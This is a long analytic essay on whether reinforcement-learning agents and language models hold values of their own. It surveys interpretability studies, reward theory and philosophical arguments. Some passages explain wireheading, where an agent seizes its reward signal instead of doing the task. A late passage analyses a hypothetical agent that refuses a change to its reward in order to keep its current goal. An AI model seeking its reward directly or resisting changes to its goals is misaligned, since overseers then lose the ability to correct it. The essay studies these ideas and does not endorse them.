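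Fox and Loewenstein argue that learning a policy directly still requires some evaluation of how well actions turned out. This counters the claim that such learning is free of value, but it doesn't show that brains use a common scale. Studies of trade-offs provide better evidence for a common scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which questions whether there is a common currency, describes an experiment in which activity in part of the frontal cortex tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for a look at attractive faces. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that when monkeys choose between juices, separate groups of orbitofrontal neurons encode the value of each offer, the juice chosen and the value of the chosen juice.

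These are correlations too, and experiments that intervene on the brain have given conflicting results. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices, but that damaging or inactivating it has had inconsistent effects. The title of another paper, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, gives one of the negative results. This could happen if the region supplies value only for learning, because an animal that had already learned the task would choose normally without it.

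In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, experimenters artificially activated dopamine neurons in mice and recorded 5,109 neurons in the striatum. The activation was enough to create action-value signals in some of the striatal neurons. This is good evidence about where the signals come from, but it doesn't show that the mice used them to choose.

An artificial agent doesn't face the problem of a common scale, because its designer has already reduced everything that matters to one number. The point about billiards still applies, as the envelope-sorting machine showed.

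### Looking for value in a Pong player

In agents with a critic, it is an open question whether the policy, the network that picks the actions, develops value estimates of its own. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for such estimates in agents that had learned the video game Pong by playing against each other. They mostly studied an agent whose critic and policy were separate networks, so that any value estimates found in the policy could not simply have come from the critic.

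The researchers wanted a probe that could find value without being trained on labelled values. They adapted contrast-consistent search, a method for language models that compares a prompt ending in "yes" with the same prompt ending in "no". In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth 0.6 to one player should be worth −0.6 to the other. The researchers showed the network each moment of a game from both sides and trained the probe to produce two outputs that add up to zero. An extra term in the training objective kept the probe from outputting zero every time.

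The probe found value in the late layers of the critic. In the policy network, it mostly found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both features reverse when the players swap places, so they satisfy the consistency condition, which can't distinguish value from any other feature with the same symmetry.

Dumas and colleagues also trained ordinary probes, using the critic's outputs as the correct answers, and these did find value in the policy network. But the probes could have computed the answer from the ball's position, much as the corridor probe did from the agent's position. The critic's outputs were also poor training targets, because they stayed nearly level until the ball had passed the agent. Dumas and colleagues call the work an initial exploration. They didn't measure how closely the probes matched the true returns, and because they didn't intervene, they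 found only a correlation in the policy network. As a useful next step, a commenter suggested making the paddle miss the ball by larger and larger margins to see whether the probe's reading fell as expected return would.

### A movable target

Researchers have had more success finding what a network steers toward. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a 3.5-million-parameter network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes still went to the corner, much as the CoinRun agent kept going right.

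About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, which roughly correspond to a map of the maze. The researchers found by inspection that 11 channels were active at the location of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the activations in them with activations recorded in other mazes. In 200 mazes, they checked the network's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. The preferred move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

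The researchers then set one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The control was partial, and moving the real cheese steered the network better than any edit did, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

The channels encode a target, in that they carry information about a location, the network uses it, and a false reading sends the network to the wrong place. The experiment doesn't show that they also encode how much reward the location will bring. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the channels could equally be perceptual. An edit that makes the network behave as if there were cheese in a new place changes something like a belief about where the cheese is, and leaves the tendency to approach cheese unchanged. The edited network sometimes ignored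 the false location, just as the original network sometimes ignored real cheese.

### Plans without a value signal

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. One bad push can make the level impossible. The agent has no built-in model of the game, but its network does several rounds of computation before each move.

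The researchers guessed that a planning agent would track, for each square, the direction from which it would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They trained linear probes to predict these two directions. Each probe had 160 parameters and took only the 32 activations for one square as input, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw picture of the board.

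Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent first formed a short route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes in its activations matched its later moves more and more closely.

The researchers tested the interventions on levels built to have a short solution and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. The researchers added the probe's vectors to the agent's activations, marking squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use and marking the start of the long route with the direction to take. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random vectors of similar size.

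| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random vectors varied widely between sets, so the smaller gaps deserve some caution. But the edits made the agent follow a particular alternative solution over a whole level. General damage to the network could hardly do that, so the agent encodes a plan and acts on it.

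This counts against the strongest form of the view that an agent's future figures only in the designer's description of it. The network wasn't built with a component for representing plans, but it learned to represent them through training by reward. However, a plan of this kind contains directions, without quantities such as expected return. The agent can drop a route blocked by a wall just by registering that the route fails, which doesn't require estimating return. Bush and colleagues probed for moves and pushes, so their results leave open whether a value estimate helps the agent choose between two routes that both work. They have also found signs of planning in a network with a different architecture and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they don't claim that agents in general learn to plan.

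### Preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large language models have value systems of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, many times over and with the options in both orders. To each outcome they fitted a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that

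P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a number. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted the preferences of larger models better. Their preferences were also less often circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest, this happened in under 1 per cent of sampled triples. Circular preferences were one of Hayden and Niv's reasons for doubting that people have value functions.

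The researchers also tested for value in the reinforcement-learning sense. They described situations that could lead to either of two final outcomes, with different probabilities. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a situation with a 70 per cent chance of the good outcome should be worth 0.7, and one with a 20 per cent chance should be worth 0.2. The preferences of larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the models seem to value some situations as means to likely results.

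All of this evidence is behavioural, and it supports the view of goals as patterns. Mazeika and colleagues also looked inside the models, training linear probes to predict the fitted utilities from a model's activations as it read each outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. Mazeika and colleagues think this suggests that the models contain representations of utility, but they report no experiment in which editing those activations changed a model's choices.

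Another reason to be careful with the probes is that Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have similar preferences. A probe trained on one model's activations might therefore predict a different model's choices almost as well. If so, it would be detecting how people generally write about subjects such as parrots and property rights, rather than values particular to that model. Training probes on one model's activations to predict another's choices would be a useful control.

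Hayden and Niv's objections to inferring value from choice also apply to *Utility Engineering*. The paper made models answer "A" or "B" and averaged the results over both orders of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would look exactly like one that valued the two outcomes equally. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. This seems too sweeping after the Sokoban result, where an edit changed the agent's route as predicted, but it is a fair objection to the paper's claim of internal utility, which so far rests only on correlations found with probes.

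### Neurons that predict success

Language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems provide a more direct test, because their training has a definite reward. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* that such models contain "value neurons". They use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers in the list that each layer passes to the next.

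They give a theoretical reason to expect value in such a model. If a policy is optimal but keeps some randomness, then

log π(a | s) = ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / τ,

where τ sets the amount of randomness. A good policy therefore contains information about value but, as with reward shaping, it fixes only how much better one action is than another. Xu and colleagues offer the formula as motivation and not as proof.

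A small two-layer neural network was trained as a probe, using temporal-difference learning, to predict from a language model's neurons whether the model's answer would be correct. After its least important inputs were removed, the probe worked about as well with fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons as with all of them. Its predictions were only moderately good before the model began its answer and considerably better at the end.

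To test whether the model needs these neurons, the researchers set the top 1 per cent of them to zero in one layer at a time. For comparison, they did the same to equal numbers of neurons chosen at random, by a probe for the next word, or by Wanda, a method that ranks parts of a network by importance. With no neurons set to zero, the model solved 75.2 per cent of 500 mathematics problems.

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Next-word neurons removed | Wanda's choice removed |
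|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The neurons clearly matter, but the damage isn't what one would expect from losing a value estimate. A model that estimated its chances of success poorly might stop early or persist with a bad approach, but it shouldn't lose nearly all its ability to do mathematics. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mention that the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that simply have very large activations, whose removal could disrupt everything downstream.

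Removing the value neurons from layer 2 barely changed accuracy on factual questions, which rose from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one set and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on another. This suggests that the removal didn't damage the model generally, but factual answers are short and may not reveal errors that build up over many steps. If the removal added a 1 per cent chance of a ruinous error at each step, a one-step answer would avoid such an error 99 per cent of the time, while a 200-step solution would avoid one only about 13 per cent of the time.

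The same paper describes "dopamine neurons", which track sudden changes in the chance of success. The researchers stopped the model after each paragraph of a solution, had it finish many times from there, and counted how often it was right. If a paragraph raises the success rate from 30 to 70 per cent, its prediction error is about +0.4. A small set of neurons predicted these errors. In the examples shown, one of them peaked at a key step and dipped at a logical mistake. Removing value neurons from earlier layers destroyed the predictions, which could mean that the two kinds of neuron form a connected reward system or that the removal damaged the model more generally.

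Even a perfect probe could not distinguish value from confidence here, because a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, which made the expected reward equal to the probability of being right. The researchers also use the value neurons to predict the model's confidence. These neurons also appeared in general-purpose models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so training on correct answers may not be what creates them. The evidence so far shows that their activity correlates with expected success and suggests that the model depends on them for something.

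Varying the reward could show whether a neuron tracks confidence or value. If correct answers earned a reward of 2 in geometry and 1 in algebra, and the model was equally good at both, a confidence neuron would respond equally to the two subjects, while a value neuron would respond more strongly to geometry. The model would have to learn with a critic, because group-relative scoring would remove the difference in scale. Raising a value neuron's activity partway through a solution should then make the model more willing to continue with its current approach, and lowering it should make the model more likely to try another.

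## Whose standard the learned values answer to

If the corridor agent does encode value, the estimates in its table are its own, at least in the sense that they are inside it. But their accuracy depends on a reward that an engineer chose. If the engineer had rewarded staying in A instead, the same estimates would be wrong.

### A reward the agent did not choose

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* (2026), the philosopher Chandra Sripada argues that every reinforcement learner depends on a standard it didn't set, because either a designer or "biology" has to specify the reward function before learning can begin. The reward function determines what the agent seeks for its own sake, and the agent learns only how to get it.

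Sripada describes an agent whose reward function ranks cheese above grapes. It may get grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about where a path leads. But if its value estimates are accurate and it acts without error, it will always choose the cheese. The same is true in the corridor with a second exit, which lies to the left of A and gives a reward of 0.1. An agent in A with correct estimates compares 0.1 with 0.81 and goes right. Further practice won't make it prefer the left exit, because every correction moves its entries toward rewards that the engineer has fixed.

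Sripada thinks this follows from how machine learning works in general. A learning algorithm adjusts some parameters, and an objective function determines which adjustments count as improvements. The algorithm can't learn the objective function in the same way, because without one no adjustment would count as an improvement. In reinforcement learning, the reward function has this role.

The argument is compatible with acquired tastes. A child who enjoys displays of athleticism and the company of his father and friends may become attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and find the team rewarding from then on. On this account, biology specifies the basis on which people form such attachments.

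The argument still applies when the agent learns its reward function too, if a fixed reward guides that learning. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes a system in which the agent learns from an intrinsic reward that has adjustable parameters and depends on the agent's whole history so far. An outer process tunes those parameters so that, over a lifetime of many episodes, agents trained on the intrinsic reward collect as much as possible of the extrinsic reward, which the task supplies. If the corridor's exit were somewhere new in each lifetime, the outer process might end up rewarding agents for entering cells they hadn't visited, although no engineer wrote that rule. But the extrinsic reward is still fixed in advance. Sripada makes the general point that higher-order rewards determine which lower-order rewards the agent can arrive at.

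Giving the agent an abstract aim doesn't help either. An agent told to do whatever morality requires might start out willing to deceive people for its own benefit, ask whether it could will that everyone did so, and stop. An agent told to do whatever its selfish interests require could understand the same reasoning and its conclusion, but wouldn't be motivated to stop.

A more promising reply compares rewards with a Bayesian reasoner's starting beliefs. People who begin with different opinions about a coin will agree after enough tosses, as long as none began completely certain. Agents that begin with different rewards might also converge on the right aims. Sripada answers that this comparison matches the wrong parts. Beliefs correspond to value estimates, which do converge. Two corridor tables that start at 0 and at 5 both end up at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The reward function corresponds to the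 rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, which evidence does not change. One such rule is the Brier score, which penalizes a forecast by the square of its error.

Sripada concludes that reinforcement-learning agents cannot be truly morally responsible for what they do, and that this includes people if people are such agents.

On the narrower question of where aims come from, Sripada's argument depends largely on the word "knowingly". He holds that an agent acts knowingly if its value estimates are accurate, and he measures their accuracy against the reward function. An agent that came to prefer the left exit would then be ignorant by definition. This assumes that the reward function is the agent's own standard, which Turner would deny of many trained agents. The CoinRun agent's failure to follow the coin was an error by the designer's reward, but it is unclear whether it was an error by any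 aim of the agent's. The argument does establish that the standard that corrects value estimates during training isn't a product of the learning it corrects.

### Evolution as the designer

One might reply that evolution specified people's rewards, just as a designer specifies an agent's. Nobody chooses to like sugar or to find burns painful, yet a person's liking for sugar is surely their own. If a reward can't belong to an artificial agent because someone else specified it, then by the same reasoning hardly anyone's basic likes are their own.

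This reply assumes that evolution and an engineer do the same job, which is only partly true. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nature doesn't define a reward function for organisms, although evolution must have produced preferences of some kind. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* calls a related problem "the reward paradox". A program that learns a video game receives its score through a dedicated channel, but an animal in the wild receives no such score. The taste of an apple is an observation like any other, and the animal has to infer its value, which depends on the animal's own condition. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is full, nervous before an exam or committed to vegetarianism, and it would be odd to count a moral commitment as part of the person's environment.

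Juechems and Summerfield suggest that animals keep track of desired internal states, called setpoints, and that reward is a reduction in the distance to them. Suppose an animal's setpoint for water is 10 units. If it has 4 units and drinks 3, the distance falls from 6 to 3, for a reward of 3. If it has 9 and drinks 3, it overshoots and the distance rises from 1 to 2, for a reward of −1. The reward for the same amount of water depends on the animal's internal state, and nobody outside the animal has to assign it.

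They also propose that people form new setpoints as they learn, for things like financial stability and moral worth. If so, people, unlike the corridor agent, can revise part of the standard by which they learn. Sripada could reply that whatever determines which setpoints a person forms was itself fixed in advance.

The comparison with evolution therefore leaves three differences. The reward expresses an engineer's preferences, whereas evolution has none. An animal also generates its rewards inside its own body, and it may be able to change some of its goals.

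The engineer's preferences matter less than they seem to. Breeders made sheepdogs keen to herd because farmers wanted their sheep moved, but the keenness is still the dog's. The other two differences depend on how the artificial agent is built. An engineer could build a robot that computes its own reward from its battery level, which would make it more like an animal in this respect than the corridor agent is. So the reply refutes the claim that a reward with an outside origin can never be the agent's own. It doesn't show that any particular artificial agent owns its reward, because people's claim to their values may rest on features that the agent lacks.

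### When the reward differs from the goal behind it

Evolution also shows that the measure a maker selects by can differ from the reward an agent learns from. Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) separates the two formally. A fitness function scores an agent's whole history, but the agent never sees this score and learns from a reward function instead. The best reward function is the one whose learners have the highest expected fitness across a range of environments.

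In one of their experiments, a Q-learning agent ran for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step it wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't add to its fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst.

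The most successful reward function gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. Every function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst in this way, and a penalty of about 0.04 worked best. Some functions rewarded relief from thirst so much that the agent drank far more often but had lower fitness.

Drinking is only instrumentally good by the fitness measure, because water is a means to eating, but it is terminally good by the agent's reward, which penalizes thirst itself. The reward is the standard for judging the agent's value estimates. When the agent is thirsty, it is therefore correct to assign a high value to reaching water, both because of the thirst penalty and because of the meals that will follow.

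Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, apply the idea to engineering and ask whether an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's. In one experiment, a simulated bird searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. It could see a worm only once it reached it, and whenever it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The researchers compared a bird rewarded only for eating with one whose reward also favoured actions it hadn't taken recently from its current location. The best mixture gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989.

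| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded for eating only | 0.009 |
| Rewarded mainly for actions not taken recently | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where the worm might be | 115.3 |

The bird that shared its designer's goal did worse than one that moved at random, because it planned with a model that couldn't predict where the food was. The bird that cared mostly about novelty served the designer far better. It could correctly assign a high value to a corridor it hadn't visited for a while, even if the corridor was empty and the trip wasted time by the designer's measure.

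Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with unlimited computation would gain nothing from a reward separate from the designer's goal. In another of their experiments, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Once it could plan eight steps, enough to reach food from anywhere, no other reward did better than the designer's own. On this account, giving the bird a different reward compensates for its limitations but doesn't make it independent. Learned values can still be right by the agent's reward and wrong by the designer's goal, so the two standards are distinct even when the designer chose both.

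*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* draws a related distinction between subjective and objective goals, where a goal is a ranking of possible histories or of gambles between them. A goal is subjective when the preferences are the agent's own and the histories consist of its observations and actions. The reward can then be worked out from what the agent observes. If the preferences are instead a designer's and the histories are what the designer observes, the goal is objective, and the agent receives a reward that reflects the designer's preferences. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which rewards can express such a ranking, and it extends from subjective goals to objective ones.

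If the corridor agent can see which cell it is in, "reach G" can be a subjective goal, because the agent could calculate the reward itself. If the engineer also wants the walls left unscratched, and only a camera above the corridor shows the scratches, two runs that look identical to the agent can earn different rewards. The agent can't rank those runs by its own observations, so the combined goal is objective.

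The definition of a subjective goal combines two things, whose preferences the goal reflects and who can calculate the reward. But an agent can calculate rewards by a standard that isn't its own. If an engineer wrote "1 for entering G" into the agent's program, the agent could calculate every reward without help, but the preference would still have come from the engineer.

### Reward as a target and reward as evidence

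In the case of the scratched walls, the reward gives the agent information about something it can't see. This suggests an evidential reading of reward, in which the signal is evidence about a hidden quantity that the agent tries to maximize. In the constitutive reading, by contrast, the agent tries to maximize the reward signal itself.

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, defends the evidential reading for people and other animals. He starts from the problem that reward must be both a simple, innate signal that can drive learning and what the agent is ultimately after, which are hard to combine. If reward is the signal from food, sex and bodily harm, then science and love are only means to more of that signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead the achievement of goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem,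 one has to explain how they acquire them. Learning a new goal seems to require a target to learn by, which the goal itself was supposed to provide. He attributes this second view to Juechems and Summerfield, among others.

In his solution, innate signals drive learning, but the target is a quantity he calls basic value, which the mind represents and tries to estimate. He compares this to judging distance by sight. Signals from the retina change a person's estimate, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina.

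A small model makes the difference concrete. Let θ (theta) be how good it really is to enter G, and let the reward be

r = θ + noise,

where the noise averages 0. The agent never observes θ. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance, or uncertainty, of 1, and that the noise also has a variance of 1. If both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives

new estimate = old estimate + w (r − old estimate),

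where w is the agent's uncertainty divided by the sum of its uncertainty and the variance of the noise. Here w = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The agent enters G and receives a reward of 1, so its estimate rises from 0 to 0.5 and its uncertainty falls to 0.5. Under the always-right policy, it now values C at 0.5, B at 0.45 and A at 0.405. If it gets a second reward of 1, w is only 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, and the estimate rises to about 0.67.

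Temporal-difference learning with a step size of 0.5 would also have moved the entry for C from 0 to 0.5 after the first reward. De Font-Reaulx notes that this rule still converges on the hidden target if the signal is right on average and the agent stores its estimates in a table. A single update therefore can't show whether an agent treats reward as its target or as evidence.

The readings predict different behavior when the agent knows something about where a reward came from. Suppose the engineer installs a button in A that sends the agent a reward of 10. If reward is the target, pressing the button is the best thing the agent can do. Researchers call this wireheading, obtaining the signal directly instead of doing what normally produces it. But if reward is evidence, and the agent knows that the button sends 10 however good or bad pressing it is, the reward carries no information about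 θ. The estimated worth of pressing stays at 0, and the agent goes to G.

An agent that didn't know how the button worked would apply the usual rule, raise its estimate of the value of pressing from 0 to 5, and keep pressing. So the evidential reading protects an agent only to the extent that it understands its own signals. In a case De Font-Reaulx gives, basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, so the estimates will never converge on the truth.

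The evidential reading is a claim about how an agent is built, and it can be false for a particular agent. A standard Q-learner, for example, has nowhere to store the information that a reward came from a button. An evidential agent needs a representation of θ separate from the reward, and assumptions about how the two are connected.

*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, a forum essay by Wentworth and Lorell (2024), argues that people are built this way. Its example is a diner eating escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. The taste is rewarding, so the diner thinks well of the dish. The diner is then told that escamoles are ant larvae, and disgust lowers the diner's opinion of the dish. Hearing that escamoles are very healthy raises it again without any reward signal, because the diner already values health. Finally, the diner reflects that people are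 automatically averse to putting insects in their mouths. The disgust would have occurred whatever the diner's values were, so it is weak evidence about them, and the diner partly reverses the earlier downgrade.

This last step is called explaining away, and ordinary beliefs change the same way. Someone who hears a smoke alarm and then notices burnt toast becomes less worried about a fire. Wentworth and Lorell expect learning about values to share other features of ordinary belief. But their evidence is mostly how people talk, such as saying "I thought I wanted X" after a disappointment. A person who tries a dish and finds it dull may have learned something about the dish but nothing new about their values.

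### What the hidden quantity could be

If estimates of θ can be right or wrong, something has to determine θ. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who optimizes for holiness. One can explain everything Kurt does in terms of holiness even if nothing in the world is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes Kurt's estimates accurate as a further question.

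Kurt's estimates may guide him well, but if nothing makes them right or wrong, they have no standard to meet.

Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, offers one way to fill the gap, which is to define a person's values as whatever consistent valuation most compactly explains the reward signals the person receives. If half of a television picture suddenly turns blue, viewers conclude that the set is faulty, not that the object on the screen has changed. Similarly, a drug rush is better explained as interference with the signals than as a sudden change in values. But if ageing or pregnancy changes someone's rewards consistently over a long period, their values have changed.

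A commenter on the essay objected that some drug users say they love the drug, while others say it hijacks their reward system. The commenter attributed this difference to how they feel about the idea of themselves pursuing the drug. If that is right, calling a signal unreliable is partly taking sides against it, not just discovering where it came from. Compactness may not settle the matter either, since "this person values the drug" and "the drug interferes with this person's rewards" can both be short descriptions.

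In an artificial agent, the programmer can decide what θ stands for. De Font-Reaulx cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework from 2016, as related to his model. In that framework, the hidden quantity is the reward function of the human the machine is meant to help. The machine's estimates are its own in that it holds them and acts on them, but the standard for their accuracy is explicitly the human's reward function.

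The evidential reading also changes Sripada's comparison with Bayesian reasoning without fully answering it. If rewards are data and not a scoring rule, experience can correct an agent's opinion about what is worth pursuing. But the agent still needs assumptions about which signals are evidence of what, and if those are wrong, more signals of the same kind may not expose the mistake. An agent that takes sweetness as a sign of healthy food will grow more confident that unhealthy sweet foods are healthy. An agent that treats rewards as evidence can therefore revise far more of its aims than a Q-learner can, but it can't revise the assumptions it uses to interpret those rewards.

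### Values in the division of the world

So far, the standard has been either reward or something that reward is evidence of. Aronowitz thinks both views leave something out, because people also value things through how they divide up the possibilities. In reinforcement learning, this division is the state space, the list of situations and actions that the agent treats as different.

Aronowitz gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha now says, thinks and feels that the rules about food don't matter. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she divides her days at sunset instead of midnight. Someone who asked whether to have something spicy would end up with a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly holds her old values, even though her explicit ones are secular.

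A natural objection is that a state space only reflects values that come from elsewhere, and Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. If a designer wants a robot to escape from hedge mazes, the best state space is the one that leads to the best plans, taking into account the computation needed to make them. The reward and the mazes determine which state space that is. The robot would need to register the height of the hedges if it had to trim them, but it needs little more than a floor plan to get out.

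People's divisions also come from buildings, habits and language, so they don't follow from current rewards in this way. In a study that Aronowitz cites, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. This is good evidence that divisions have sources other than reward, but the study was about perception, not choice. Aronowitz says she knows of no experiment on whether people's former values persist in how they divide things up now.

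Aronowitz also draws a consequence for how values can improve. Hamza, for example, wants to protect birds. When he buys windows, he compares single panes with double panes and picks the double ones, which are slightly safer. He knows that a visible coating makes far more difference, but he doesn't sort the windows by whether they have one. If he does this regularly, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds, not just a poor planner. Zaid starts out indifferent to birds but picks up his brother's habit of noticing what affects them. In her view, this gives Zaid a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to start caring about birds explicitly. This would be a way to revise one's aims without starting from reward, and Sripada's picture doesn't include it.

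It is less clear that the division is itself a kind of valuing. Asking "meat or dairy?" doesn't favour either answer, and Masha might keep asking out of habit without caring about the result. The weaker claim that a division limits what an agent can value is easier to defend. The system in Jiang's example can't tell its two situations apart, so it has to value them equally whatever the reward. Likewise, Hamza can't prefer coated windows to uncoated ones in a decision that never distinguishes them.

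The direction of influence is also in dispute. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) points out that in most applications a designer specifies both the reward and the states. It proposes that in natural agents the two arise together from a goal. For someone who only wants to walk to the park, all the routes there are equivalent. If they also want coffee, the routes divide into those that pass the café and those that don't. The proposal explains how a goal can create a distinction, but not why Masha keeps one after giving up the goal behind it.

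The question becomes practical in deep reinforcement learning, because nobody writes out a list of states for the network. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, stress that such agents construct their own states and may never arrive at states with the Markov property, which the standard theory assumes. They argue that maximizing reward is then not enough as a principle, and that an agent also needs a drive for coherence, meaning a complementary fit between itself and its environment. They propose rewards that are complex numbers, whose imaginary part can represent coherence. They present this as a foundation for future agents.

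Engineers choose the sensors, shrink the images and design the layers of such a network, so they determine which differences can reach it at all. Within those limits, training determines which differences the network keeps. If two screens look alike but lead to different returns, training to reduce errors in the value estimates pushes the network to separate them. Training, rather than an engineer's instruction, led the maze network to devote channels to the cheese and the Sokoban network to mark squares with directions. But reward was the main pressure behind these divisions, so Aronowitz could count them as mere reflections of reward, like the maze robot's floor plan.

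Language models are closer to Masha. They learn to predict human writing before anyone trains them with rewards, so they begin reward training with distinctions that came from people's languages and concerns. Reward training may change how a model acts without removing those distinctions. Researchers could test whether the distinctions then affect the model's choices the way Masha's old categories affect her lunch, by changing how a model separates two kinds of case while leaving its training reward alone.

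### Four senses of "own"

The word "own" has at least four meanings in these arguments. A standard or an estimate may be the agent's own because it is located in the agent, because the agent uses it, because the agent can revise it, or because the agent endorses it. Any of the first three can be true without the others.

| | Located in the agent | Used by it | Revisable by it | Endorsed by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
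| A Q-learner's value estimates | Yes | Yes | Yes, while it is learning | No |
| The reward for reaching G | No, in the engineer's program | Only through learning | No | No |
| A critic that engineers discard after training | Only during training | For learning, not for acting | During training | No |
| A person's sense of what is rewarding | Yes | Yes | Partly, on most accounts | Sometimes |

Where a standard is stored matters least to whether it is the agent's own, because an engineer could move the corridor's reward program into the agent's casing without changing anything the agent learns or does. Whether the agent still uses the standard matters more, since there is little reason to call a standard the agent's once it no longer affects the agent. After training ends, the reward for reaching G affects the corridor agent only through the table that training produced.

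Revisability is a matter of degree. The Q-learner can correct its estimates but not the reward. The evidential agent can also discount a reward that it has reason to distrust. A person may be able to go further, by forming new goals or, if Aronowitz is right, by adopting new ways of dividing up the world. Sripada's argument implies that revisability is always partial, since each revision relies on something that stays fixed while it takes place. No agent could own a standard if owning one required having chosen it by an earlier standard that the agent also owned.

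Endorsing a value requires an attitude toward one's own valuing. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay imagines a sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't endorse it and so avoids it. The enjoyment is in the sadist and may be hard to get rid of, but the refusal seems to better reflect what the sadist values. The corridor agent can neither endorse nor reject its reward, because its table has entries for cells and steps but none for being an agent that seeks G.

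An agent could resist a change to its reward without endorsing that reward. Suppose that the agent is in B, can plan ahead, and is offered a switch that would make it seek the left exit from then on. By its present reward, refusing is worth 0.9 and accepting is worth 0, because after accepting it would leave without ever entering G. It therefore refuses, but an agent that sought the left exit would refuse the opposite switch for the same reason, and an agent with almost any other goal would also refuse to have it replaced. The sadist's refusal is different because it goes against something the sadist finds rewarding. An agent could do the same only if it could judge a reward by something other than its size.

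## What follows for saying that a learned agent has a goal

People who work with trained agents often say that an agent wants something, such as to win a game or reach an exit. A listener can conclude different things from this depending on the speaker's view of goals.

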